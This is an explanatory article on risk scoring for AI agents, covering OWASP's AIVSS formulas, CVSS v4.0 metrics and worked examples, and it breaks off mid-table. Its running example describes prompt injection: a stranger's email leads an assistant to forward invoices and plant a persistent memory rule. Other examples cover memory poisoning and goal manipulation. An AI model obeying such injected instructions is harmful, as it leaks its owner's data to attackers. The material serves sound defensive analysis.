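# Static risk scores for AI agents: how AIVSS and similar frameworks are designed and validated

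## What does a risk score for an AI agent measure?

A risk score for an AI agent is a number, or a tier such as High or Critical, that summarizes how much harm the agent, or a flaw in it, could do. Security teams use these scores to decide what to fix first. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, often with memory that persists between conversations and with little human approval. The field has no single accepted definition of an agent, as OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, acknowledges in the specification of its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS is the best known of the scoring frameworks for agents.

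One example of an AI agent is an email assistant that reads mail from outside, sends mail in its owner's name, keeps long-term notes and acts without asking first. It is an agent because it chooses its own steps. If asked to arrange a trip to Lisbon, it might search old messages, write to a hotel and save the confirmation for next time.

The language model inside the assistant receives both the owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text. A thief who wants the owner's invoices can therefore send an ordinary-looking message that includes an instruction to find and forward them. If the assistant complies, the thief gets the invoices without a password or malicious software. Placing hostile instructions in text that an AI system reads is called prompt injection. The same message could also instruct the assistant to save a rule in its memory that copies of all invoices go to a certain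 address, and the leak would then continue even after the owner deleted the message.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how much harm a successful attack would do. Likelihood is the chance that someone carries out a successful attack within a given period. Risk combines the two, most simply by multiplying them. Suppose one flaw in an AI assistant would cost its owner $100,000 if exploited and has a 1% chance of being exploited this year, while another would cost $5,000 and has a 50% chance. The first flaw is more severe, but its expected loss is $1,000, compared with $2,500 for the second, so a team that ranks by risk would fix the second flaw first.

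The standard severity scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score excludes information about current threats and local conditions. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the base score measures severity and is no substitute for a risk assessment. The score does reflect likelihood to some extent, because part of it measures how easy an attack would be, but even an easy attack may never happen if nobody uses the product.

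The difference matters more as the number of known flaws grows. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's public disclosures had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and argues that security teams need data on exploitation, exposure and business impact to set priorities. Context can change a grade a great deal. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that reviewed 9,967 cloud security findings rated High and re-graded 75% of them. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the flagged resource. The new grades are better only if later events support them, but a team using the original ratings would have had very different priorities.

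### A flaw, a deployment or a model

The phrase "the agent's score" is ambiguous. The score may describe a single flaw, such as a bug that lets hidden text in a message reach the email assistant's model. A CVSS base score describes a single flaw and stays the same wherever the product runs.

A risk score may instead describe an agent's design in a particular deployment. A dentist's practice might require approval before an assistant sends each message, while a bank might run the same product with no approval step and a link to the payments system. An assessor could rate the bank's version as more dangerous without knowing of any bug in either.

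The score may instead apply to the underlying model, which thousands of different agents can use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a CVSS-style proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The proposal grades jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model past its own safeguards, by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

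Companies disagree about whether a given problem is a flaw in the model or in the application around it. NVIDIA argues that when attackers copy a model by querying it, the model is working normally and the weakness lies in the application's access control and output handling. It treats deliberate poisoning of training data as the one unclear case. Red Hat rates AI flaws on its own tiers, largely by what an attacker gains, and treats unexpected model behaviour separately. Prompt injection in the email assistant could count as a flaw in the model, for following a stranger's instructions, or in the assistant's design, for letting a model that reads strangers' mail also send mail. That choice determines who receives the score and who has to fix the problem. AIVSS falls between the two, since it starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to the agent's characteristics.

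### How CVSS v4.0 works

The current version of CVSS is FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (1 November 2023). An assessor describes a flaw by choosing a value for each of eleven base metrics, five of which concern exploitability, meaning how an attacker gets in.

| Metric | What the assessor judges | Values, most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
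| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must get around built-in defences | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Whether success depends on particular conditions in the target | None, Present |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether a person other than the attacker must take part | None, Passive, Active |

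The remaining six metrics concern impact, and each takes the value High, Low or None. Three cover the loss of confidentiality (VC), integrity (VI) and availability (VA) in the vulnerable system, which is the one with the flaw. The other three (SC, SI, SA) cover the same losses in subsequent systems, which are any others affected as a result.

An agent's score depends a lot on where one system ends and the next begins. FIRST treats a system that exists only to serve another as part of that other system, so a database used only by a smart speaker is part of the speaker. By that rule, the email assistant's private store of notes is part of the assistant, and a false note planted there is a loss of integrity in the vulnerable system. The company mail server is a subsequent system because everybody uses it.

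The chosen values, written in a fixed order, make up a vector string. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker feeds malicious instructions to a publicly reachable agent, which then uses its access to internal code-generation tools to infect the company's systems. The exploitability half of the vector is `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:A`, which means that the attacker can work from anywhere on the internet, has no defences to get around, depends on no special conditions and needs no account, but another person must knowingly do something for the attack to succeed. The impact half is `VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:H/SI:H/SA:H`, which means that the attacker can read, alter and shut down everything in the agent and in the systems beyond it. The base score is 9.4.

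The vector's "Active" value for user interaction looks wrong, because it requires a person other than the attacker and the scenario has none. In another example, OWASP justifies the same value by citing the attacker's own dialogue with the agent, which the CVSS definition excludes. A single wrong value can move a flaw from one tier to another. Two other vectors in the same document differ only in Privileges Required, and the score is 9.3 when no privileges are needed and 8.7 when low privileges are needed.

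Those two numbers fall on either side of a boundary. CVSS v4.0 has four severity bands above zero:

| Band | Score |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 to 3.9 |
| Medium | 4.0 to 6.9 |
| High | 7.0 to 8.9 |
| Critical | 9.0 to 10.0 |

The bands are conventions, and they have changed. A comparison by NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, shows that CVSS v2.0 had no Critical band and labelled everything from 7.0 upwards High. The scores are based on experts' judgements of which groups of vectors are worse than others. The eleven base metrics allow 104,976 combinations, but the scale has only 101 values, so many different flaws share a score.

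### Why designers of agent frameworks want more than CVSS

The argument for scoring agents separately is that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act on it. OWASP's example is a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 that allows SQL injection, an old kind of attack in which someone enters database commands into an input field. OWASP considers the flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor, so it argues that the severity should rise from High to Critical. Similarly, an injected instruction does little damage in a version of the email assistant that can only sort mail into folders, but a good deal in one that can send mail.

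CVSS may also be a poor fit for some AI flaws. Gomstyn and Jonker, in *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*, relay advice from FIRST that the system can help with model poisoning, denial of service and information disclosure, but may help less with problems that mostly concern bias, ethics or law. They include prompt injection among the latter, which is odd because it can cause harm that CVSS measures. If a stranger's message makes an AI assistant forward invoices, for example, the result is a loss of confidentiality, which has its own CVSS metric.

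Defenders of CVSS can also argue that v4.0 can already represent most of what makes an agent dangerous. The subsequent-system metrics cover damage beyond the agent, and OWASP itself tells assessors to judge these by everything the agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. The score can also reflect human approval. FIRST gives accepting a prompt or security warning as an example of Active user interaction, so an assistant that must ask its owner before sending a message would get a different vector from one that doesn't.

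Organisations use the environmental metrics to account for local circumstances. They can raise or lower any base value to match their own installation, and state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter to them. If a service normally runs with administrator rights but one company runs it with reduced rights, that company can lower the impacts from High to Low. A further metric, Exploit Maturity, records whether attacks or working attack code exist. The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* presents these additions as the way to turn a worst-case base score into a score for a particular deployment. FIRST also provides a standard method for adding metrics for particular sectors without changing the official ones.

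This reply holds for much of the SQL injection example. If the flaw exposes the whole database, confidentiality loss is already High in the passive tool, and CVSS has three separate metrics for harm the agent spreads to other systems. The reply is weaker for memory. A false note in the email assistant's long-term store can keep causing leaks for months, but the nearest CVSS metric, Recovery, is supplemental and doesn't affect the score. CVSS also has no obvious metric for an injection that works one time in ten because the model's responses vary. Attack Complexity explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs, and Attack Requirements covers chance only when it comes from conditions in the target, such as a race between two processes.

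In practice, vendors and public databases typically publish only CVSS base scores and leave the rest of the specification's scoring to the user. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*, Christopher Turner, a senior adviser to the National Vulnerability Database, calls organisations' reliance on base metrics "simply incorrect". A framework that makes assessors look at the agent could therefore help, even where CVSS could in principle record the same information. But assessors might count the same fact twice, for example by rating the subsequent-system impacts High because the assistant can send mail and then adding points because it has powerful tools.

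### Static scores and how to judge them

CVSS base scores and AIVSS scores are both static, meaning that an assessor computes them from a description of a design or flaw without observing how the agent behaves. A score from live testing, by contrast, might come from sending the email assistant a thousand hostile messages and counting how many it obeyed. A static score takes little effort to produce and is available before the agent goes into service, but it can't be more accurate than the description it is based on.

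The scores are also ordinal, meaning that they give an order but the distances between them have no meaning. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 5 to 6 need not match the step from 9 to 10. OWASP accepts this for AIVSS and tells users not to average scores. It also tells them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are Critical, but to act on the difference between 6.8 (Medium) and 7.2 (High). That last instruction is hard to reconcile with the others, because the 7.0 boundary is borrowed from CVSS and does not correspond to any particular change in an agent.

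Anyone deciding whether to trust such a score first needs to know whether it covers the right things. A score for the email assistant based on how many tools it has, but not on who can write to it, would miss the attack's route.

Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or one assessor on two occasions, reach the same score. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 07/14/2026* (2026) lists NIST's ratings alongside those of JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for the same flaws. On one flaw from 2025, they agreed on six of eight metrics. JetBrains rated the attack as highly complex, while NIST's analyst, who could identify no condition that would make it so, rated it as simple. They also disagreed on whether the damage extended to other systems, the judgement agent scoring depends on most.

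Agreement between assessors is not enough to make a score useful, because assessors who gave every agent a 9 would agree perfectly without distinguishing between agents. A useful score also needs predictive validity, the degree to which scores correlate with later outcomes such as attacks or losses. The relevant outcome depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A severity score should correlate with the damage done by successful attacks, so a flaw that scores 9.4 but is never attacked is not evidence against the score. A likelihood score should correlate with how often attacks happen, and a risk score with total losses. OWASP describes the output of AIVSS as severity in some places and as risk in others, so it is unclear which outcome AIVSS scores should predict.

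## How is an AIVSS score calculated?

An assessor calculates an AIVSS score by taking the CVSS base score of one flaw and rating ten characteristics of the agent that has it. The ratings raise the score part of the way from the base score towards 10. The score rises less if nobody has yet shown how to exploit the flaw, and any defences the agent has against the flaw lower the score.

The latest version appears to be v0.8, dated 19 March 2026 in Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). Version 1.0 was expected in 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), but there was no sign of it by early December.

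An AIVSS score is hard to interpret without its version number because assessors still use v0.5, which gives very different results from v0.8. Version 0.5 averages the base score with the sum of the ten ratings. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, used v0.5 and gave an AIVSS score of 6.3 to a finding with a base score of 8.9. Under v0.8, that finding would score at least 8.9 unless the assessor gave credit for defences.

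### Who runs AIVSS and what it covers

OWASP's *Other Projects* lists AIVSS as an Incubator project, its category for early-stage work. Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security* names four leaders for v0.5: Ken Huang, who writes books on AI; Michael Bargury, founder of the security company Zenity; Vineeth Sai Narajala of Amazon Web Services; and Bhavya Gupta of Stanford University. Tim Marple has since joined them. More than 100 people contributed to v0.5 over ten months, and it received over 1,000 public comments before the project released v0.8. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and other OWASP projects co-published v0.8.

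OWASP sorts the security problems of agents into ten core risks and works through one example of each. The table gives each example's base score and final AIVSS score.

| Core risk | What goes wrong | Base | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | An attacker gets the agent to use its tools harmfully | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | The agent exceeds its authorised permissions | 8.7 | 9.7 |
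| Cascading failures | A failure in one agent sets off failures in others | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | An attacker subverts the way agents coordinate | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | An attacker poses as a trusted person or agent | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Memory and context manipulation | An attacker plants false information in the agent's memory | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| Insecure critical systems interaction | The agent damages physical equipment or an essential service | 6.9 | 9.2 |
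| Supply chain and dependency risk | An attacker tampers with a library, model or service that the agent relies on | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve | 2.1 | 7.1 |

The categories overlap, as OWASP acknowledges. The attack on the email assistant begins as goal manipulation, because a stranger's message replaces the owner's instructions. It becomes tool misuse when the assistant forwards the invoices, and memory manipulation if it saves the rule about copying future ones. The formula has no term for the category, but the choice may still affect the score indirectly, because OWASP gives assessors a list of the characteristics that matter most for each category. For memory manipulation these are persistence, context and opacity.

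The order of the list is a poor guide to priorities. OWASP says it runs from most to least severe in the judgement of experts, with goal manipulation last. But in a December 2025 survey, the project's own contributors put goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, behind access control violation and close to critical systems interaction.

### The ten amplification factors

OWASP calls the ten characteristics amplification factors. The assessor rates each factor 0, 0.5 or 1, using the criteria summarized in the table.

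| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in test environments or on non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | No outside access, or read-only tools | Can read and write, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services or databases |
| Language | Accepts only structured inputs | Uses natural language to search and answer, but not to act | Natural-language prompts directly drive planning and tool use |
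| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as one user's location | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Complete records of its decisions | Partial or fragmented records | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts for one session | Long-term memory lasts across sessions |
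| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for example a separate account for each tool | Can take on new roles, or cross between customers' separate areas of a shared system |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in complex groups or swarms |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

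The factor sum is the total of the ten ratings and runs from 0 to 10. Every factor has the same weight, so long-term memory adds as much as the power to act without approval.

Some ratings for the email assistant are easy. It sends real mail without asking and keeps long-term notes, so autonomy and persistence are both 1. Its owner's typed requests directly drive what it does, so language is also 1. It works alone and from a single account, so multi-agent and identity are 0. Its tools can read and write but only reach one mailbox, which fits the description of 0.5. If its logs record what it sent but not why, opacity is also 0.5.

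The other three factors are harder to rate. An inbox could be a narrow signal or a broad one, depending on how much of the owner's life it covers. The assistant's wording varies from one run to the next, but whether its limits are strict or weak depends on what its developer has tested. A saved rule such as "copy all invoices to this address" is only a note, but it changes how the assistant behaves from then on, which is close to changing its own settings. The factor sum is 5.0 if the assessor chooses the lower value for all three factors, and 6.5 if the assessor chooses the higher values.

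The criteria also leave gaps. An agent that works with five known partners in a fixed sequence has too many partners for a 0.5 on the multi-agent factor, but it isn't really a swarm. A coding agent gets a 1 for self-modification if it writes and runs any code, even in a sealed test environment that it can't affect.

OWASP is also inconsistent about what the assessor is rating. It defines 0 to mean that the agent lacks the characteristic, which suggests that each agent needs rating only once. But it tells assessors to produce a new set of ratings for each flaw, and in its examples it often rates only what is relevant to the attack. In the supply chain example, an attacker hides malicious code in a software library, and the agent gets 0 for language because the attack doesn't involve natural language, regardless of whether the agent uses it. In the impersonation example, OWASP rates the attacker's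 deepfake system, giving it 1 for opacity because the deception is meant to be undetectable.

If a company rates an agent once and uses the same factor sum for every flaw in it, AIVSS will rank those flaws in the same order as CVSS, assuming equal threat and mitigation values. AIVSS can change the order only if the ratings differ between flaws, which requires the company to make ten judgements for each flaw.

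In the tool misuse example, OWASP counts the same fact in both the base score and the factors. It rates the impact on other systems High because the agent is connected to internal development tools. It then scores the tools factor 1 because the agent has access to internal code-generation tools.

No single person is likely to know enough to rate all ten factors. OWASP recommends that a security lead run the assessment, with developers explaining how the agent works and the security operations team describing its controls and logs. The ratings need revising whenever new kinds of attack appear or the agent gains a new tool, model or memory store. For example, a new tool may allow a previously read-only agent to delete files.

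### The formula

AIVSS v0.8 calculates a score with two equations. The first gives the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), which is the number of points to add to the base score. The second adds those points and then adjusts the total for defences.

```
AARS  = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS = (base score + AARS) × mitigation factor
```

The first term, 10 minus the base score, is the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum, which OWASP calls the "Agentic Risk Gap". Dividing the factor sum by 10 gives the largest share of that gap that the agent's characteristics can add to the score. If an agent has a factor sum of 5, that share is half, so a flaw with a base score of 6 could rise by at most 2 points, to 8. This keeps the score from going above 10. It also means that a given agent adds more points to a minor flaw than to a serious one, because the minor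 flaw starts further from the maximum.

The base score must come from CVSS v4.0. OWASP does not accept v3.1 scores because the two versions describe a flaw's effects on other systems differently, so a company with only a v3.1 score must first reassess the flaw under v4.0.

The two remaining inputs each have three permitted values.

| Input | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 | Attackers are already exploiting the flaw |
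| | 0.97 (default) | Working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists |
| | 0.50 | Nobody knows of an exploit |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 (default) | Defences are absent or ineffective |
| | 0.83 | Some defences exist, but they are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic attacks |
| | 0.67 | Effective defences work consistently in real conditions, and the owner has validated them |

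Both defaults are pessimistic. OWASP sets the default threat multiplier almost as high as the value for active attacks because it expects attackers to turn a published demonstration into a real attack very quickly. It treats 0.67 as a provisional lower limit, reasoning that no defence removes all the risk from an agent.

The threat multiplier changes only the points that the agent adds, so a flaw in an agent with a factor sum of 0 scores the same whether or not anyone is exploiting it. The mitigation factor applies to the whole score, including the part from CVSS.

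To qualify for 0.67, a defence should also block an action if it stops working, where applicable. Suppose the email assistant has a filter that checks outgoing messages for invoices. If the filter crashes and messages go out unchecked, the assessor should not count it as a strong defence. A filter that nobody has tested against realistic attacks earns 0.83 at best.

### A worked example: the poisoned memory

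The memory example shows the whole calculation. A disgruntled employee plants false information in a database that the company's public relations AI agent searches before writing. The agent relies on the false entries and leaks internal data.

In OWASP's CVSS assessment, the attacker must be on or near the company's network, already have high privileges, and get around built-in defences. These requirements lower the score. The attack needs no special conditions in the target and no action by anyone else. OWASP rates the loss of integrity High because the agent can no longer rely on its own store of facts. It rates the leak Low because the agent reveals only some of its data. It also rates the loss of availability Low and assumes no damage to other systems. The base score is 5.8 (Medium).

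The agent gets 1 for autonomy, language, context, opacity, persistence and self-modification. It gets 0.5 for tools, non-determinism and multi-agent, and 0 for identity. The factor sum is therefore 7.5. With the default threat multiplier and no credit for defences, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The distance from the base score to 10 is 10 − 5.8 = 4.2.
2. The agent covers 0.75 × 0.97 = 0.7275 of that distance, or about 73%.
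3. The AARS is 4.2 × 0.7275 = 3.0555.
4. The total is 5.8 + 3.0555 = 8.8555, and multiplying by a mitigation factor of 1.00 leaves it unchanged.
5. Rounding to the nearest tenth gives 8.9, which is High.

Some of the ratings don't seem to match the criteria. OWASP gives the agent a 1 for self-modification, reasoning that it changes its own knowledge through retrieval. But retrieval only reads the database, and the employee made the changes. A 1 also requires an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code. The 1 for language is also doubtful. OWASP justifies it by saying that the harm comes out as natural-language text, but the criterion is whether natural-language prompts drive the agent's actions. An assessor who gave 0 for self-modification and 0.5 for language would get a factor sum of 6.0 and a score of 8.2, which would still rate the flaw as High.

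The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Total before rounding | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8555 | 8.9 | High |
| Attackers are exploiting the flaw | 8.95 | 9.0 | Critical |
| No known exploit | 7.375 | 7.4 | High |
| Partial mitigation | 7.3501 | 7.4 | High |
| Strong mitigation | 5.9332 | 5.9 | Medium |
| Memory lasts for one session only | 8.6518 | 8.7 | High |
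| Limited identity switching | 9.0592 | 9.1 | Critical |

The lack of a known exploit lowers the score by 1.5 points. Strong mitigation lowers it by 3, the largest effect in the table and the only one that brings the flaw down to Medium. The judgement about defences therefore needs the most evidence. If the assessor chose both strong mitigation and no known exploit, the score would be 4.9, which is below the original base score, even though OWASP describes the base score as a floor.

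Changes to a single factor have much less effect. In this example, each half point on the factor sum adds about 0.2 to the score, so the email assistant's range of 5.0 to 6.5 would change the score by about 0.6. Small changes can still matter near a boundary. The original score of 8.9 is the highest in the High band, and another half point for identity makes the flaw Critical. Raising the threat multiplier from 0.97 to 1.00 also makes it Critical, although this adds less than a tenth of a point before rounding.

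A finding of strong mitigation is enough to lower this score to Medium. Without any credit for mitigation, the company would have to restrict the agent until the factor sum fell from 7.5 to 2.5. It could do that by requiring approval for every action, removing the agent's long-term memory and making several other changes, but the result would be a very different product. The instructions include no rule on whether a company that adds an approval step should lower the autonomy rating, claim a mitigation or do both. Doing both would give the company credit twice for the same safeguard.

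### Reading the result

OWASP treats the single rounded number as the main result. Its guidance describes the factor sum, the multipliers and the AARS as optional supporting evidence, but its standard reporting format requires them, along with the CVSS vector and all ten ratings. Following the reporting format is better practice, because a reader who sees only "8.9" can't tell whether the assessor assumed that an exploit exists or gave credit for defences.

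The bands have the same boundaries as in CVSS, but OWASP warns that the scores are not directly comparable. A trivial flaw in a powerful agent may score 7.1 in AIVSS, but a flaw has to be serious in itself to score that high in CVSS. A company that keeps both kinds of score in one list should label each with the framework it came from.

The rules against averaging scores and against comparing decimals within a band also apply here. Under these rules, a team should give the poisoned memory (8.9) and the goal manipulation example (7.1) equal priority, because both are High, and treat the water treatment example (9.2) as more urgent than either. This is a strange result, since 8.9 is far closer to 9.2 than to 7.1.

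OWASP also tells teams to set priorities by AIVSS score rather than CVSS base score because the ratings can change the order of the flaws considerably, but only one pair changes order in its own ten examples. The cascading failure has a lower base score than the impersonation attack (7.1 against 7.4) but a slightly higher AIVSS score (9.4 against 9.3). Both AIVSS scores are Critical, so they count as equal under the rule about bands.

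The remaining rule applies when the added points far exceed the base score. OWASP then advises teams to restrict the agent before they work on the flaw, for example by limiting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. Of the ten examples, only goal manipulation meets this condition, with a base score of 2.1 and another 5.0 points added for the agent. In that example, an attacker gradually shifts the aims of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP gives the same advice for the poisoned memory example, although the agent adds only 3.1 points to a base score of 5.8.

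The arithmetic supports the advice. If the owner of the online assistant required approval for its actions, limited its memory to one session and stopped it from changing its own goals, the factor sum would fall from 6.5 to 4.5 and the score from 7.1 to 5.5. A partial fix that lowered the base score by one point would lower the final score by less than 0.4, because the agent's characteristics add more to a lower base score.

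But that follows from the formula and doesn't show that restricting an agent prevents more harm than repairing it. Attackers can't exploit a weakness that has been completely fixed, however powerful the agent is. The advice makes most sense for weaknesses such as prompt injection, which developers can rarely remove completely. For an ordinary bug with a patch available, a team that followed the advice literally could leave the bug open for weeks while it redesigned the agent.

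## How far does the score depend on the formula?

The score depends heavily on the formula. OWASP's current ratings for its ten example flaws produce seven Critical scores and three High ones under the v0.8 formula. The same ratings produce one Critical score, six High and three Medium under the v0.5 formula.

### What v0.8 does to minor and serious flaws

The behaviour of the v0.8 formula is easiest to follow by looking at how much of the distance to 10 remains once the agent's points are added. Without any credit for defences, the formula rearranges to:

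```
10 − AIVSS = (10 − base score) × (1 − share covered)
share covered = (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
```

The next table gives the score for a range of flaws and agents, with the default threat multiplier of 0.97 and no credit for defences.

| Base score | Factor sum 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
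| 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The agent's characteristics hardly affect the scores of serious flaws. At a base score of 9.4, all ten factors together add at most 0.6 points, and the flaw is rated Critical whether the agent is a simple lookup tool or runs a power station. But at a base score of 2.1, the factors can add 7.7 points, raising a trivial flaw's score to 9.8.

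The same is true of disagreements about the ratings. The email assistant's factor sum could reasonably be anything from 5.0 to 6.5. That range changes the final score by less than 0.1 for a flaw with a base score of 9.4, and by 1.1 for a flaw with a base score of 2.1.

The more powerful the agent, the less the flaw itself affects the score. With a factor sum of 7.5, a full point on the base score changes the result by less than 0.3, and no flaw can score below 7.3 unless the assessor gives credit for defences or finds no known exploit. Seven of OWASP's ten examples have a factor sum of 7.5 or more. In six of them, the eleven CVSS metrics could only affect whether the flaw was rated High or Critical. In the other, an attack on an agent that coordinates other agents, the factor sum is 9.5, which makes any flaw Critical.

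The formula produces a score even when there is no flaw. A base score of 0 and a factor sum of 6.5 give 6.3, which is Medium. Nobody would score a flaw that doesn't exist, but very small flaws get similar scores. A flaw with a base score of 1.0 would score 6.7 in the same agent.

Partial repairs therefore barely lower the score, but removing the last trace of that flaw would take it from 6.7 to zero. This makes sense only if a trivial flaw in a powerful agent is nearly as dangerous as a serious one. That may be true of some prompt injections, where a single success lets the attacker use everything the agent can reach, but it is much less plausible for a flaw that only reveals the agent's version number.

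The threat multiplier has a similar bias because it applies only to the points that the agent adds. A flaw with a base score of 9.4 gains at most 0.3 points when its status changes from no known exploit to active attack. For OWASP's goal manipulation example, which has a base score of 2.1, the lack of a known exploit lowers the score from 7.1 to 4.7. News of real attacks therefore changes the score least for the flaws that could do the most damage. If none of the ten examples had a known exploit, four would be Critical, four High and two Medium.

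### Ceilings set by mitigation

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, so it also sets a maximum. A flaw with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7 (Medium), and one with partial mitigation at most 8.3 (High), whatever the flaw does and however powerful the agent is.

Within OWASP's examples, the choice of mitigation value decides the band almost by itself:

| Mitigation, applied to all ten examples | Critical | High | Medium |
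|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak (1.00) | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Partial (0.83) | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Strong (0.67) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In one of the ten, false data leads an AI agent to shut down a city's water supply. The score is 9.2 without mitigation and 6.1 with strong mitigation. The city would lose just as much water if the mitigation failed, so 6.1 is a poor description of severity. It can be defended as a priority score, because a flaw behind a proven defence can wait.

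OWASP could have avoided the ceilings by applying the mitigation factor only to the agent's added points, as it does with the threat multiplier. The water flaw would then score 8.4 with strong mitigation, and no score could fall below the CVSS base score. That would also fit OWASP's view that no defence removes all the risk from an agent. But a company with an excellent defence against a flaw rated 9.4 could never bring the flaw's score below the Critical band.

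### The v0.5 average

Version 0.5, from July 2025, used a simpler formula:

```
AIVSS = (base score + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier
```

OWASP chose a plain average because it considered the flaw and the agent equally important. With the default threat multiplier of 0.97, each additional point for the flaw or the agent adds 0.485 to the score, whatever the value of the other. The multiplier applies to the whole score. For a flaw with no known exploit, OWASP suggested lowering it only to about 0.91, compared with 0.50 in v0.8. The equation has no term for mitigation.

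Averaging lowers the score whenever the factor sum is below the base score, which is a drawback in a system meant to show how agents amplify flaws. Eight of the ten worked examples in v0.5 scored lower than their base scores, one stayed the same, and only goal manipulation scored higher. With the default multiplier, a flaw in an agent with a factor sum of 4.0 or less could not reach High even if its base score was 10.

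In the supply chain example, the formula lowered a base score of 9.3 to a final score of 5.0 (Medium). An attacker slips malicious code into a popular software library and takes complete control of any machine that starts an agent built with it. The factor sum was only 1.0 because OWASP reasoned that this was an ordinary software attack with the agent as its victim. OWASP wrote that the low factor sum "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score". Few security teams would give a complete takeover medium priority because the agent on the machine was not very autonomous. Version 0.8 fixed this by starting from the base score, which can only increase until any mitigation is applied.

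The older version had the practical advantage of showing both components beside the result in its standard output, as in `CVSS:9.3/AARS:1.0`, so a reader could see why a severe flaw had a moderate score. In v0.5, the AARS was the factor sum itself.

The published v0.5 scores also contain errors. In seven of the ten examples, the printed factor sum is higher than the total of the ratings listed beside it. For instance, the ratings for tool misuse add up to 7.0, but the printed sum is 8.5. OWASP says it adjusted the sums to match a ranking of the risks, which may explain the mismatches. With the correct totals, cascading failures and the attack on the coordinating agent drop from High to Medium, leaving two High scores instead of four. All ten sums in v0.8 are correct.

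### An earlier weighted formula

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an earlier version in the project's code repository, covers AI systems in general. It uses a weighted sum:

```
AIVSS = (0.3 × base + 0.5 × AI-specific + 0.2 × impact)
        × temporal adjustment × mitigation multiplier
```

Each organisation can change the suggested weights. The AI-specific part is the product of nine ratings between 0 and 1, for factors such as robustness, data sensitivity and governance, adjusted for the model's complexity. The mitigation multiplier runs from 1.0 for strong defences to 1.5 for weak or absent ones, so in this version poor defences raise the score.

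The score is supposed to run from 0 to 10, with the usual four bands. But the formula multiplies nine fractions together, and nine ratings of 0.8, each of which counts as severe, have a product of only 0.13. With the suggested weights, the total stays below 2 even if every input takes the worst value listed, so every possible flaw is rated Low.

The worked example in OWASP's repository describes a complex model with easily manipulated behaviour, poorly protected sensitive data and weak defences. It gives a score of 0.323 and classifies this as Low risk. The listed inputs produce about 0.23, but this arithmetic error matters much less than the scale, because an assessor could rate every item sensibly and still conclude that a badly exposed system needed no urgent attention.

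### The same ten scenarios under both versions

Versions 0.5 and 0.8 score the same ten scenarios, with some details changed. OWASP changed both the ratings and the formula, so the published scores alone can't show which change mattered more. The next table separates the two effects by applying both formulas to each set of ratings. It uses the v0.5 factor sums as printed.

| Scenario | Base score | Factor sum, v0.5 → v0.8 | Published v0.5 score | Old ratings, new formula | New ratings, old formula | Published v0.8 score |
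|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.5 → 9.0 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
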